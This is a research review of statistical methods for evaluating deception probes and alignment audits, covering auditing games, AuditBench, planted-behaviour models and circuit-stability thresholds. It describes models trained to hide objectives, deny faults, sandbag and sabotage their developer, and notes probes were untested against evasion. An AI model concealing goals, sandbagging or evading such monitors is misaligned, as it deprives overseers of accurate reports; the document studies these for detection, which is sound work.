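The agents in both benchmarks also had instructions to misbehave. Hollinsworth and colleagues partly address this with questions that models developed in China often answer falsely for political reasons. All four types of probe reached at least 0.98 on every model except the smallest. This test was easier than classifying everything a model says, because it used only answers that an automatic judge rated as clearly truthful or maximally deceptive. The probes also detected false denials in most of the planted models the researchers tested.

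None of these experiments included attempts to evade the probes. *Did you lie?* (2026), a related evaluation of lie detectors, lists adversarial pressure on the detector and a broader range of motives among the factors it leaves out. A model that learns to avoid detection could behave differently from all the models tested here.

### Random splits and held-out datasets

Whether a probe seems to generalise depends heavily on how researchers divide their data. In a random split, they pool the examples from all the datasets and set some aside at random for testing. In leave-one-dataset-out testing, they train on all the datasets but one, test on the one left out, and repeat this for each dataset.

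Natarajan and colleagues show that a near-perfect score on a random split is compatible with poor transfer. When they trained a probe on 80% of a dataset and tested it on the rest, the AUROC was at least 0.993 for nine of the ten datasets. The default probe, trained on simple facts, averaged 0.689 on the same ten. This isn't a pure comparison of random splits with leave-one-dataset-out testing, because a leave-one-dataset-out probe would have trained on the other nine datasets.

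Probes trained on varied data can lose much less performance in new situations. Hollinsworth and colleagues' most complex probe scored 0.998 on held-out FIBS transcripts from the same 28 families, and their strongest probe scored 0.987 on SHADE-Arena.

Holding out one MASK dataset while training on the other four makes the test easier than it seems, so researchers should hold out the whole benchmark. They should also make every other choice without looking at the held-out data. Natarajan and colleagues used 50 examples from each of three test datasets to choose their best single pair of instructions. They excluded those examples from the final scores, but the test datasets had still influenced the choice.

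Leave-one-dataset-out testing produces one score per dataset, and the lowest score is as informative as the average. A probe that averages 0.9 but scores 0.4 on sandbagging is a poor choice for detecting sandbagging. The method only tests kinds of deception for which someone has collected data.

### False alarms in a new setting

A probe's false-alarm rate depends on which honest responses researchers used to set its threshold. Suppose the probe's scores on honest responses follow a normal distribution, and the threshold sits where 1% of them exceed it. In another setting, honest responses may score higher because they are longer, more technical or partly fictional. If their average score rises by one standard deviation, 9% will exceed the same threshold, and if it rises by two, 37% will. The AUROC within the new setting could stay the same, because it doesn't change when honest and deceptive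 scores rise by the same amount.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported detection rates of 95% to 99% at a threshold set to give 1% false alarms on ordinary chat data. Natarajan and colleagues found that the default probe flagged many harmless examples of fiction, so its false-alarm rate on a creative-writing service could be far above 1%.

Hollinsworth and colleagues set their thresholds on the test data itself, using the honest steps from the same scenarios. This allows a fair comparison between detectors, but the 1% false-alarm rate follows from how the thresholds were set and doesn't predict the rate elsewhere. On BashArena, the general follow-up question caused false alarms in long episodes, so they asked about "a hidden side task" instead. A monitor in real use would need a question that works when the threat isn't known so precisely.

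The false alarm rate also depends on whether it is counted per step or per episode. SHADE-Arena episodes with Qwen3.5-397B last about 31 steps on average. If each honest step has an independent 1% chance of triggering an alarm, about 27% of honest episodes will trigger at least one. Alarms probably cluster in certain episodes, which would lower this figure, but a per-step rate isn't enough to calculate by how much.

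Before relying on a threshold, a developer would therefore need honest transcripts from the setting where the probe will run. By the 3/n rule, 300 independent transcripts without an alarm would put an upper bound of about 1% on the false-alarm rate per transcript. 300 steps from ten transcripts would not, because steps from the same transcript aren't independent.

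## Audits of models with planted behaviours: one model, few teams, and larger benchmarks

Researchers can measure a probe's error rate in one setting quite precisely because the probe scores thousands of responses, but an audit of a whole model takes skilled people a lot of work and produces a single verdict. Auditing games test whether such audits succeed. The organisers plant a behaviour in a model, so they can check the auditors' report against a known answer, which they wouldn't have for an ordinary model.

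### Four teams and one planted model

The best-known auditing game appears in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025). According to *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025), the planted model in this game exploited systematic biases in reward models, which score a language model's responses during training, and concealed that it did so. For example, if a reward model gave recipes too much credit for containing chocolate, such a model would put chocolate in its recipes without saying why. Three of the four human teams that investigated the planted model detected its objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

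Three successes in four attempts is a rate of 75%, but the exact 95% interval runs from about 19% to 99%. It contains every success rate p that satisfies both of these conditions:

4p³(1 − p) + p⁴ ≥ 0.025

1 − p⁴ ≥ 0.025

The left side of the first line is the probability of at least three successes, which becomes too small when p is low, and the left side of the second is the probability of at most three, which becomes too small when p is high. The Wilson interval for the same data is 30% to 95%, so the choice of formula matters with only four observations. Both intervals include success rates at which the method fails for most teams and rates at which it nearly always works. If all four teams had succeeded, the one-sided lower bound would still have been only 47%.

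These intervals also assume that the four teams are a random sample of auditors. People who take part in such games may be much better at interpretability than those who would audit models routinely, and a statistical formula can't correct for that difference.

### Comparing tools with a handful of teams

Organisers usually also want to know which tools helped. Teams in the Marks game used SAEs among other techniques, and *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) describes teams identifying the objective by inspecting active features. To show that a tool made the difference, organisers would have to compare teams that had it with teams that didn't.

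Fisher's exact test suits such small comparisons. It assumes that the tool makes no difference, so every way of distributing the successes among the teams is equally likely. Suppose three teams with a tool all succeed and three teams without it all fail. There are 20 ways to choose which three of the six teams succeed. One gives this result and one gives the reverse, so the two-sided p-value is 2/20, or 0.10.

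| Successes with the tool | Successes without it | Two-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 3 | 0 of 1 | 0.25 |
| 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0.10 |
| 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 0.03 |
| 4 of 4 | 1 of 4 | 0.14 |
| 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0.008 |

With three teams in each arm, no result can reach significance at the 5% level. With four in each arm, a result reaches it only if every team with the tool succeeds and every team without it fails. If one team without the tool also succeeds by luck, the p-value rises to 0.14. In a game with four teams where only one lacks the tool, the p-value can't fall below 0.25.

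A low p-value would also mean little unless the organisers assigned teams to the two arms at random. If one team has less access than the others and fails, we can't tell from the result whether the cause was the missing tool or the people on the team. The same problem arises if the team with the most access succeeds.

Real tools probably help less than in these perfect splits. If a tool raised the success rate from 50% to 80%, organisers would need about 36 teams in each arm to detect the difference with 80% power. Recruiting 72 teams is unrealistic, and Sheshadri and colleagues point out that a team can't play the same game again once it has learned the answer.

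### What organisers can repeat

There are several ways to make an auditing experiment larger, and each supports a different claim.

| What researchers repeat | What stays the same | What they learn |
|---|---|---|
| Runs of one automated auditor | Auditor, model, behaviour | How much luck affects one auditor's search |
| Teams | Model, behaviour | How often auditors find this behaviour in this model |
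| Planted models | Behaviour | Whether success depends on how researchers planted the behaviour |
| Behaviours | Training recipe | What kinds of behaviour auditors can find |

An auditing game with four teams and one model can show how results vary between teams, but not between models. Adding 20 more teams would narrow the confidence interval for that model, but it wouldn't show whether auditors could find a different hidden objective, or the same one in a model trained differently.

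The Marks game does show that skilled auditors can find a hidden objective in at least one model trained to conceal it. Three successes are ample evidence of this, and they refute the view that such training always defeats an audit. A game that auditors lose can likewise refute the claim that audits always succeed. Sheshadri and colleagues cite a sandbagging game run by Taylor and colleagues (2025), in which prompt access alone was not enough to identify the models that were deliberately underperforming.

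Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, tested five models but used only one auditor, a person working with an automated agent. Three of the models had been trained to sabotage Anthropic (but not to hide it), and two were benign. The auditor identified all three saboteurs and flagged neither benign model.

Someone who knew there were three saboteurs among the five models would label all five correctly by guessing 10% of the time. By the earlier calculation for three successes in three, the detection rate for such saboteurs could be as low as 37%. With two benign models, the false-alarm rate could be as high as 78%. Treutlein and colleagues write that the result suggests their audit would detect current Claude models if those models were overtly trying to sabotage the company. That is plausible for saboteurs like these three, but the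 study had one human auditor and no saboteur that tried to hide.

Automated auditors make audits much easier to repeat. Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, gave the model from the Marks game to an agent with chat, data analysis and interpretability tools. Individual runs solved the game 13% of the time, partly because the agent fixated on its early hypotheses. Running many agents in parallel and pooling their findings raised the rate to 42%.

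If each human team had also had a 13% chance, three or more of the four would have succeeded only 0.8% of the time. So even four teams are enough to show that people did better than single runs of this agent, but not why, since the teams and the agent may have differed in time and tools as well as skill.

### AuditBench: 56 models and an automated investigator

AuditBench is the largest of these benchmarks so far. Sheshadri and colleagues planted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B, including flattery, opposition to AI regulation, invented citations and a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. They planted each behaviour by training either on example conversations that show it or on fictional documents that describe it. They then trained the models not to admit their behaviour, using a weaker or a stronger method. This produced 56 models, one for each combination of behaviour,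 planting method and concealment method.

The investigator is an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. It talks to the model with the planted behaviour until it has written 25,000 tokens, then lists ten guesses about what the behaviour is. Another language model counts the run as a success if any of the ten is right, which is more lenient than requiring a single answer. Sheshadri and colleagues tested 13 sets of tools with 16 runs per model, which gave 896 runs for each set and 11,648 in all.

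The default agent could only chat with the model. Some of the other sets added what Sheshadri and colleagues call black-box tools, which change how the agent prompts the model but don't look inside it:

- text completion, in which the model continues raw text outside a chat
- user sampling, in which the model writes the user's next message
- prefilling, in which the agent writes the first words of the model's reply

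In the scaffolded versions, a second language model writes up to 100 varied prompts at a time and returns all the results to the agent.

| Tools | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Text completion, user sampling or prefilling, unscaffolded | 34.5–35.0% |
| Scaffolded text completion | 58.0% |
| Scaffolded user sampling | 53.2% |
| Scaffolded prefilling | 51.6% |
| Summaries of pre-run test conversations (from a tool called Petri) | 30.9% |
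| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

#### How precise the ranking is

If all 896 runs were independent, the standard error of the 35.5% would be 1.6 percentage points. But the runs come in groups of 64 per behaviour, and some behaviours are much harder to identify than others. The default agent identified the strong concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but the tendency to defer to users even when they are wrong in only 17. If the intra-cluster correlation were 0.5, again only an illustration, the 896 runs would give about as much information as 28 independent ones, and the standard error for a claim about new behaviours would be about nine points.

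Comparisons between tools are more precise than this because every tool was tested on the same 56 models, so differences in difficulty between models partly cancel. The gain of 16 to 22 points from scaffolding is probably real for behaviours like these. The ranking of the three scaffolded tools is much less certain.

A tool's average effect can also hide large gains and losses on individual behaviours. The summaries lowered the overall success rate by about five points. With them, the agent found the deferential behaviour in 41 runs instead of 17, and the animal-welfare behaviour in 37 instead of 60. A benchmark with only one of these behaviours would have made the summaries look helpful or harmful, depending on which it included.

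#### White-box tools and the type of training

White-box tools read or change a model's activations. Sheshadri and colleagues tested five such tools, including SAEs and activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. The tools' effect depended on how the audited model was trained.

| How the behaviour was planted | Concealment training | Average change in success with white-box tools |
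|---|---|---|
| Documents | Weaker | +6.7 points |
| Conversations | Weaker | Less than 1 point |
| Documents | Stronger | −3.5 points |
| Conversations | Stronger | −3.8 points |

The average over the four rows is close to zero. A study that used only the models in the first row would have found that interpretability tools help auditors, while one that used only those in the last row would have found that the tools hinder them. Sheshadri and colleagues warn about this and recommend testing auditing tools on models from many training recipes, because nobody knows which recipe produces models most like a future dangerous one.

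Activation oracles, one of the two strongest white-box tools, beat the default agent on 8 of the 14 behaviours. A tool with no effect would do at least that well about 40% of the time.

The clearest success for SAEs was on one model that opposes AI regulation. The default agent identified the behaviour in 1 of 16 runs, compared with 8 of 16 for the agent with SAE features (p = 0.016). The features related to AI governance and criticism of government, which led the agent to ask about AI policy. But the benchmark contains 672 such comparisons (12 added tool sets on 56 models), and about five gains this large could arise by chance. This model was also one of the 12 that Sheshadri and colleagues had used to develop their tools. Over the whole benchmark, SAEs gave little benefit on any type of model.

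#### What the larger numbers leave unchanged

All the investigators in the main results are copies of one small model, so the benchmark measures how well a tool works for that agent. In two thirds of the runs that offered unscaffolded text completion, the agent never used it. When honesty steering made models admit to faults they didn't have, the agent investigated those faults. The tools could rank differently with a better agent. The 16 runs per model measure how much one auditor's results vary by chance, so they don't replace a varied set of auditors.

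The models are also less varied than their number suggests, because groups of them share a training pipeline. Sheshadri and colleagues scanned 11,060 transcripts for side effects and found that in about a fifth of them, the model had continued past its own reply and invented one from the user. Nearly all of these transcripts came from models with the stronger concealment training, and an error in the data for that step caused the problem. They corrected the data, retrained the affected models and repeated the experiments. In a study of a single model with a planted behaviour, an error like this could make the model unusually easy to spot, or distract every team that examined it.

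An auditing tool may also fail on a model because the model seldom shows its planted behaviour. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 AuditBench models against criteria fixed in advance. To pass, a model had to show its behaviour on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it, and the lower confidence bound on its lead over the original Qwen3-14B had to be above 20 points. Seven of the 13 passed (confidence interval 29% to 77%). Sheshadri and colleagues had found that every model showed its behaviour more strongly than the original Llama did, but that is an easier test, and the screening seems to have used the smaller Qwen versions of the models.

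### The same behaviour planted in different ways

AuditBench doesn't hold the strength of a behaviour constant across training recipes, so the differences found between recipes could partly reflect how often each model shows the behaviour. Szablewski and colleagues controlled for this. They used three harmless behaviours: believing false facts about baking cakes, preferring Italian food, and bringing up submarines whenever the subject is military.

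Szablewski and colleagues planted each behaviour in OLMo 2 1B, a small open model, by seven methods. Six fine-tune the finished model on documents, conversations or pairs of better and worse answers, each with or without unrelated data mixed in. The seventh edits the data for a stage of OLMo's original training, so the model learns the behaviour along with everything else in that stage, which is closer to how an accidental behaviour might arise. They adjusted the training until nearly all the versions of a behaviour showed it at rates within six points of the version made by the seventh method.

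The researchers then used four tools to try to recover the behaviour from activations on prompts unrelated to it. For every behaviour, the results differed widely between training methods, although the models behaved almost alike. The ranking of the methods also changed from one behaviour to another, and sometimes when the researchers repeated the work on Google's Gemma 3 1B. However, the seventh method, which produced the most realistic models, gave the lowest or second-lowest scores for activation oracles and steering on every behaviour.

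Other changes to the training recipe also mattered. Mixing in unrelated data, which is supposed to make a planted behaviour harder to find, lowered the accuracy of activation oracles in two of eight comparisons, raised it in two and made little difference in four. Generating the submarine data in a different way made the models trained on it harder to interpret, though they showed the behaviour just as often. When the researchers trained a new model on conversations written by one with a planted behaviour, activation oracles identified the copied behaviour 16.3% of the time, compared with 41.1% for the original models.

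Szablewski and colleagues got similar scores, however, when they trained the cake models with three different orderings of the training data. This is weak evidence that planted models are stable across seeds, because the tools recovered the cake behaviour poorly, and scores near zero have little room to vary. The researchers acknowledge that they lacked the resources to repeat the test on a behaviour the tools find more easily.

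Szablewski and colleagues recommend against treating a result on a single planted model as meaningful by itself. That would include the model in the Marks game if the aim is to rank tools. The existence claim isn't affected, because it needs only one model. Their own study covers only three behaviours, all harmless, in models with about a billion parameters.

### When planting a behaviour damages the model

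Recipes may differ partly because some damage the model in ways that can't be detected from how often it shows the behaviour. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to Train Your Model Organism*, compared two cake models that showed the behaviour at the same rate, about 71%. One answered ordinary questions normally, while the other repeated itself. They argue that a planted model should also keep the original model's general knowledge and conversational ability, and that its reasoning and activations should look natural.

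They applied these criteria to existing planted models, and the scores varied with the training recipe. In a set of 80 small models trained to follow a hidden decision rule, chat quality was 86% of the original model's, and the naturalness of the written reasoning was 47%. Retraining on pairs of preferred and rejected answers restored much of both.

The same scores predicted how well some tools worked. Among 19 of Szablewski and colleagues' models, general knowledge scores correlated at 0.76 with the success of the logit lens, a tool that translates activations from a middle layer into words. Treating the 19 models as independent gives a confidence interval of roughly 0.47 to 0.90, but they share three behaviours and one base model, so the real uncertainty is larger.

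This result seems to conflict with the finding that the most realistic training made behaviours harder to recover, but the two studies used different tools and mean different things by realism. Szablewski and colleagues refer to the stage at which the behaviour enters, while Wang, Bau and Wallace refer to how closely the finished model resembles the original.

Wang, Bau and Wallace then built their own planted models from Llama 3.1 8B, with biases in medical reasoning linked to a patient's gender, age or race. An automated auditor investigated 163 models that showed their bias reliably. For gender bias, an interpretability tool recovered less about the bias from models that kept more of their chat quality (correlation −0.40). For race bias, it recovered more from models that kept more of their medical accuracy (+0.49). The 163 models support estimates within each bias, but a claim about biases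 in general rests on a sample of three, and the relationship changed direction between two of them.

The researchers describe these links as correlational. They recommend training on preference pairs and advise against mixing in ordinary chat data, which made the models' reasoning less natural in all six comparisons. They also recommend blending the weights of the planted model with those of the original:

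W = (1 − q) · W_original + q · W_planted

Setting q = 1 gives the planted model, and q = 0 gives the original. In one model with age bias, the behaviour stayed about as frequent down to q = 0.8, and general ability recovered as q fell. At 0.6 and below, the behaviour was no longer frequent enough to count as planted. The researchers acknowledge that a model tuned this way could score well on these criteria and still be unrealistic in some other respect.

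### Planted and natural behaviours

Sheshadri and colleagues raise an objection that applies to all of these experiments: a planted behaviour may differ from one that arises by accident. Training on one narrow behaviour changes a small and readable part of a model's representations, so a planted behaviour may be easier to find than one that grew out of the whole training process. Deliberate concealment can make a planted behaviour harder to find, whereas an accidental fault, such as a habit of inventing citations, may not be hidden. Success rates in auditing games could therefore be higher or lower than they would be for natural behaviours, and running more games with planted models won't show which.

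Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, found a way to test explanations of natural behaviour. Nobody knows the true cause of such a behaviour, but researchers can change the prompt and see whether the behaviour changes as an explanation predicts. Their pipeline has four steps:

1. Run a model on tens of thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations, and collect 30 responses to each.
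2. Have another language model read the responses and flag something unexpected.
3. Have an agent run 5 to 15 experiments, each of which edits the prompt and measures how often the behaviour then occurs.
4. Have a separate judge check how well the experiments support the agent's explanation.

In one case, Gemma 3 27B had to explain a program with a function called randomNum(max, min). The function returns whole numbers from 2 to 11 when given 10 and 2, but Gemma gave the wrong range in 26 of 30 responses. When the agent renamed the two inputs a and b, the error appeared in only 1 of 30. Gemma apparently relied on the names rather than the arithmetic.

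Karvonen and colleagues turned these experiments into a test for interpretability tools. A predictor, usually Claude Opus 4.8, read a conversation and a claim that a certain edit would change the behaviour, then estimated the probability that the claim was true. They labelled a claim true if the edit had moved the rate of the behaviour by at least 50 percentage points, and false if it had moved it by at most 15. The gap between the thresholds makes it less likely that sampling noise produces a wrong label, since with 30 responses per condition the standard error of a difference can be as large as 13 points.

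Some predictors could also query the model's activations through SAEs, activation oracles or a natural-language autoencoder, which describes activations in words. None of the three tools led to better predictions than reading the conversation alone. This held for both models in the main test and for predictors from three companies. The tools' outputs changed some predictions, but the helpful and harmful changes cancelled out. The outputs usually mentioned both the prompt feature and the behaviour, but almost never included a statement that one caused the other. In the outputs of the natural-language autoencoder, an automatic judge found an explicit causal statement for only 0.6% of the true claims.

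Karvonen and colleagues attribute the contrast with auditing games to where the evidence is. A model trained to keep a secret word may represent that word in its activations even though it appears nowhere in the prompt, so an auditor can look for whatever seems out of place. In the randomNum case, the cause is already in the prompt and nothing looks out of place.

This is a reasonable explanation, but the experiment changed the task as well as the origin of the behaviour. Auditors in a game search for an unknown behaviour, while the predictor already knows the behaviour and judges a proposed cause. The tools might do worse at that task on planted models too. Testing the same predictor on claims about planted behaviours would separate the two explanations.

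The test also covers only behaviours that a clean edit to the prompt can switch on or off, and anyone with access to the model could make that edit themselves. Karvonen and colleagues accept this and treat the test as a proxy for harder cases, such as whether a model behaved well because it suspected it was being tested. They also consider the argument that interpretability tools are better at suggesting hypotheses than at choosing between them. They looked at four published cases in which the natural-language autoencoder had suggested the cause of a strange behaviour. In all four, Opus could guess the cause from a description of the behaviour alone. Four cases can't show that the tool never suggests anything new, but these were published as examples of its use, so they should be among its best.

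## How far a claim should reach: published proposals and a worked example

The results of every experiment described so far could be reported as a narrow claim or a broad one. When three out of four teams find a planted objective, the organisers can write that auditors found it in this model, or that auditing works. Since 2025, researchers have published several proposals for how to choose, and these conflict on some points.

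### Saying which models a claim covers

Trott asks researchers to say which population of models they want to describe before they generalise from one model. They also need to say what two models must have in common to have "the same" circuit, since head numbers are arbitrary. He borrows his answer from neurophysiology, where researchers match cells across animals by what they do, when they are active and what they connect to, even though the animals' neural circuits differ.

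Trott's main example is the induction head, which performs the induction task described earlier. It relies on a previous-token head, which copies the identity of each token to the next position. The induction head uses this information to find which token followed the current one the last time it appeared. He lists five axes along which such a mechanism might correspond between models.

| Axis | What the models share | Example claim about induction heads |
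|---|---|---|
| Function | A component that does the same job | Both models have heads that complete repeated sequences |
| Position | Its layer, or its relative depth | In both, these heads are about halfway through the network |
| Development | When it appears in training | In both, they form after about 2 billion tokens |
| Relation | Its links to other components | In both, they depend on a previous-token head in an earlier layer |
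| Configuration | Its place in the space of weights | In both, their weights lie in the same region of that space |

Trott cites support for induction heads on every axis except configuration. A mechanism can correspond on one axis but not another. For example, his Pythia heads matched in timing but not in layer.

He considers the objection that only function matters, and accepts that it is probably the only axis on which two circuits must agree. But he argues that agreement on the other axes makes it more convincing that the circuits are the same. He also considers the objection that his test was too easy, because he studied a very simple kind of head in closely related models. He replies that a field that hopes to generalise should at least succeed in such cases.

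Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, suggest that when a finding doesn't recur, researchers should look for a level of description at which it does and make the claim at that level. If SAE features change between seeds but the subspace they occupy doesn't, the claim should be about the subspace.

This is good advice, but it sets no limit on how general the restated claim can become. "The model represents names somewhere" will hold for every seed because it is so vague. The restated claim should still make a prediction that an experiment could show to be wrong.

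### Comparing with a network that has learned nothing

A claim about a population of trained models is also uninformative if the finding would turn up in an untrained one. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes a test for this. Suppose a method gives a trained model a score T, such as the accuracy of a probe. Researchers apply the same method to B copies of the model with random weights and calculate

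p = (1 + number of random copies that score at least T) / (B + 1)

With 20 random copies, the smallest possible p-value is 0.048, just below the usual 5% threshold. With 100, it is about 0.01.

The paper tries the test on three probing tasks, each with 100 randomised networks. In the first, linear probes predicted the sentiment of 1,000 film-review sentences from each layer of BERT. Probes on every layer of the trained model did much better than random guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on the randomised networks. The likely reason, also suggested for SAEs on random networks, is that the randomised networks' activations still carry information about the input words, so a probe can learn that "awful" is negative.

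When the probes identified parts of speech, only BERT's middle layers beat the random copies. The last task was to predict the latitude and longitude of places from Pythia 160M's representations of their names. The random versions kept the trained token vectors and randomised only the layers after them. The token vectors alone explained about 45% of the variation in location, and random layers reduced this to about 38%. The trained layers did better than the random ones, and clearly better towards the end of the network, so the model adds some spatial information to what the token vectors already contain.

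This shows that beating random guessing is weak evidence that BERT computes sentiment, not that BERT lacks information about sentiment. The choice of baseline depends on the claim. Someone who claims that the model learned a concept needs to know whether training produced the signal, but someone who only wants a working detector doesn't.

The paper separates four ways in which an explanation can fail:

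- estimation error, such as variation across seeds and datasets
- misspecification, where even the best explanation of the chosen type fits poorly
- non-identifiability, as with rival circuits that work equally well
- a mismatch between what the researchers measured and what they claim

Larger samples reduce only estimation error. A study with thousands of prompts and dozens of seeds can still measure one thing and claim another.

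Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) examine the mismatch between claims and evidence in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, using refusal as an example. If a probe can predict from a layer's activations whether a model will refuse a request, the evidence supports "refusal is decodable from this layer". If changing the activations changes how often the model refuses, the evidence supports "intervening here changes refusal under the tested conditions". Neither result shows that the researchers have found *the* refusal mechanism, or that the intervention will work against new attempts to bypass the model's safeguards.

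Joshi and colleagues also examined 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers and found that the wording of roughly half could suggest more than the evidence supports. They judged the wording by verbs such as "encodes" and "mediates", which many researchers use loosely. The figure therefore measures how often the wording could mislead readers, not how often the findings are wrong.

### A minimum overlap for circuits

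Méloux and colleagues suggest calling a circuit stable only if the mean Jaccard index between circuits from at least 100 bootstrap samples is above 0.8. Researchers could still publish a circuit that falls short, with a warning about its structure. Méloux and colleagues call the threshold tentative and want wider discussion before anyone treats it as a standard.

It would exclude most of the circuits in their own study. Of the eight combinations of model and task in the earlier table, only subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 small passes the bootstrap test, and that circuit usually has a single edge. Even the averages for new datasets and paraphrased prompts fall just short.

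Whether this is too strict depends on what an unstable circuit indicates. In an example from *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, an input X is 0 or 1, two components A and B each copy it, and the output is 1 if either A or B is 1. A alone reproduces the output perfectly, and so does B alone. If a discovery method returned A on half the bootstrap samples and B on the other half, the mean Jaccard index would be about 0.5. The result would fail the threshold even though every sample produced a working circuit.

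More bootstrap samples wouldn't distinguish the candidate circuits, but intervening on A and B would. If A is set to 1 while X is 0, the full system outputs 1, but the circuit with only B predicts 0. Setting B to 1 instead rules out the circuit with only A, which leaves the circuit that contains both. In a large model, however, researchers don't know in advance which interventions will separate the candidates.

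Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, found a circuit for indirect object identification in GPT-2, then searched for an alternative with a penalty on every edge in the first. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 edges and shared only 96, a Jaccard index of 0.041. Each chose the right name every time with all other edges set to zero.

This shows that very different circuits can do the same task, but two details limit what it implies for the threshold. The search deliberately avoided overlap, so it doesn't show that an ordinary method would sometimes find one circuit and sometimes the other. The two circuits may also be less independent than they look. When Chen and colleagues removed the first circuit's edges and kept everything else, accuracy fell to 46%, about chance for a choice between two names, even though 93% of the second circuit remained. Either some of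 the 96 shared edges are essential to the second circuit, or other remaining edges interfere with it. In both cases, the second circuit isn't a backup that takes over when the first is removed from the normal model.

A circuit can overlap heavily with a reference circuit and still perform badly. Hanna and colleagues found a circuit for indirect object identification that contained at least 90% of the components in the hand-built circuit but had a faithfulness of 0%. On subject-verb agreement, a circuit overlapped heavily with the one found by exact patching but performed much worse, probably because it lacked one crucial edge from the input to the first feed-forward block.

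The overlap is therefore worth reporting, but 0.8 is a poor threshold on its own. Researchers should also test each bootstrap circuit on the same new prompts. If the circuits differ but all work, the sensible claim is that the method finds one of several sufficient circuits. Makou and colleagues recommend keeping the edges that appear in most repeated runs. If the circuits differ and many of them fail, the results don't justify any claim about a circuit for the task.

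### One deployed model as the whole population

All of these proposals assume that researchers want to generalise. Trott considers the objection that interpretability describes individual models, as a case history describes one patient. He replies that most researchers hope to find mechanisms that many models share. He also quotes a 2020 essay by Chris Olah and colleagues, who helped establish research on circuits. They wrote that if mechanisms were not universal, researchers would have to concentrate on "a handful of models of particular societal importance".

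When a company audits a model before release to find out whether it conceals its errors, the population is that one model. Variation between training runs therefore does not contribute to the standard error.

Prompt variance remains, and it may be more serious than in ordinary research. The relevant population is everything that users will type, including attempts to make the model misbehave. If 300 sampled conversations contain no failures, the failure rate could still be as high as about 1% by the 3/n rule, which would mean 10,000 failures a day for a model that handles a million conversations. People trying to cause a failure will also find prompts that a random sample would almost never include.

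The auditor's tools also add variance, because an SAE's features depend on its own seed even when the audited model is fixed. The conclusion no longer applies once the developer trains the model further, because the updated model is a new population of one.

Studying a single model is therefore legitimate, provided that the claim names it.

### One finding, four claims

Consider a hypothetical study of how a language model adds days of the week. The team uses two templates:

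- "The parcel left on Monday and took two days, so it arrived on"
- "Today is Monday, so in two days it will be"

Seven days and delays of one to six days give 42 prompts per template, or 84 across the two templates. The team tests 40 of them, 20 from each template. It searches all the attention heads and finds that head 14.3 has the largest effect. Replacing that head's output with its output on a prompt that names a different day changes the model's answer on 36 of the 40.

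| Reach of the claim | What the 40 prompts support | Further test |
|---|---|---|
| These prompts | Patching head 14.3 changed 36 of 40 answers | None, since the result is exact |
| These two templates | The head probably matters for most of their 84 prompts | Run the other 44 prompts, and patch other heads for comparison |
| This model, however the question is phrased | The head matters in at least two phrasings | Write about 30 new templates |
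| This architecture | At least one model has such a head | Define the head by its function, then look for it in models with other seeds and training data |

For these prompts, the team can state without a confidence interval that changing the head's output changes the answer. The experiment doesn't show that the head stores the day or performs the addition.

For a claim about these two templates, the Wilson interval for 36 out of 40 is 77% to 96%. The interval would be somewhat narrower if it allowed for the team having already tested nearly half of all the prompts. But it is also too optimistic, because the team picked the head that did best on these same 40 prompts. Testing the remaining 44 prompts would solve both problems, since it would complete the population and test the head on prompts that played no part in choosing it. The team should also patch the other heads in the layer on these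 44 prompts, because the comparison on the original 40 was bound to favor the chosen head.

The team should report the templates separately. Suppose the head changed the answer on all 20 parcel prompts and on 16 of the 20 others. If the head were equally important in both templates, a split at least this uneven would occur about one time in ten, so the result is only weak evidence that the templates differ.

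**This model.** Running all 84 prompts doesn't test a third way of asking the question. If the intra-cluster correlation is 0.5, the original 40 prompts provide about as much evidence for a claim about this model as four independent ones. Bootstrapping over whole templates doesn't help, because with two templates each resample can only contain the first twice, the second twice, or one of each. The 100 resamples that Méloux and colleagues recommend would only repeat these three datasets.

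The team therefore needs new templates, preferably written by people who don't know about head 14.3, along with sentences from ordinary text. Suppose it writes 30 templates and counts the head as important in a template if patching changes most of the answers. If the head is important in all 30, it probably matters in at least 90% of such templates. If it is important in 20, the 95% confidence interval is 49% to 81%, and the team should claim only that the model uses this head for some phrasings. Someone auditing only this model could stop here, after replacing the invented templates with the kinds of questions real users ask.

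To extend the claim to the architecture, the team has to restate the finding by function, because head numbers don't carry over to other copies of the model. For example, it could say "a head in the middle layers carries the starting day to the last token, and the answer depends on it". The team should fix this definition before looking at other models, because a search through hundreds of heads with a flexible definition will usually find a match.

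The claim then needs testing on copies of the model trained from other seeds. Finding such a head in all nine seeds of a small Pythia model would give the lower bound of 72% calculated earlier, if a model that small can do the task. This would still be a claim about a training recipe, because all nine copies learned from the same data. A claim about the architecture would also need models trained on different data.
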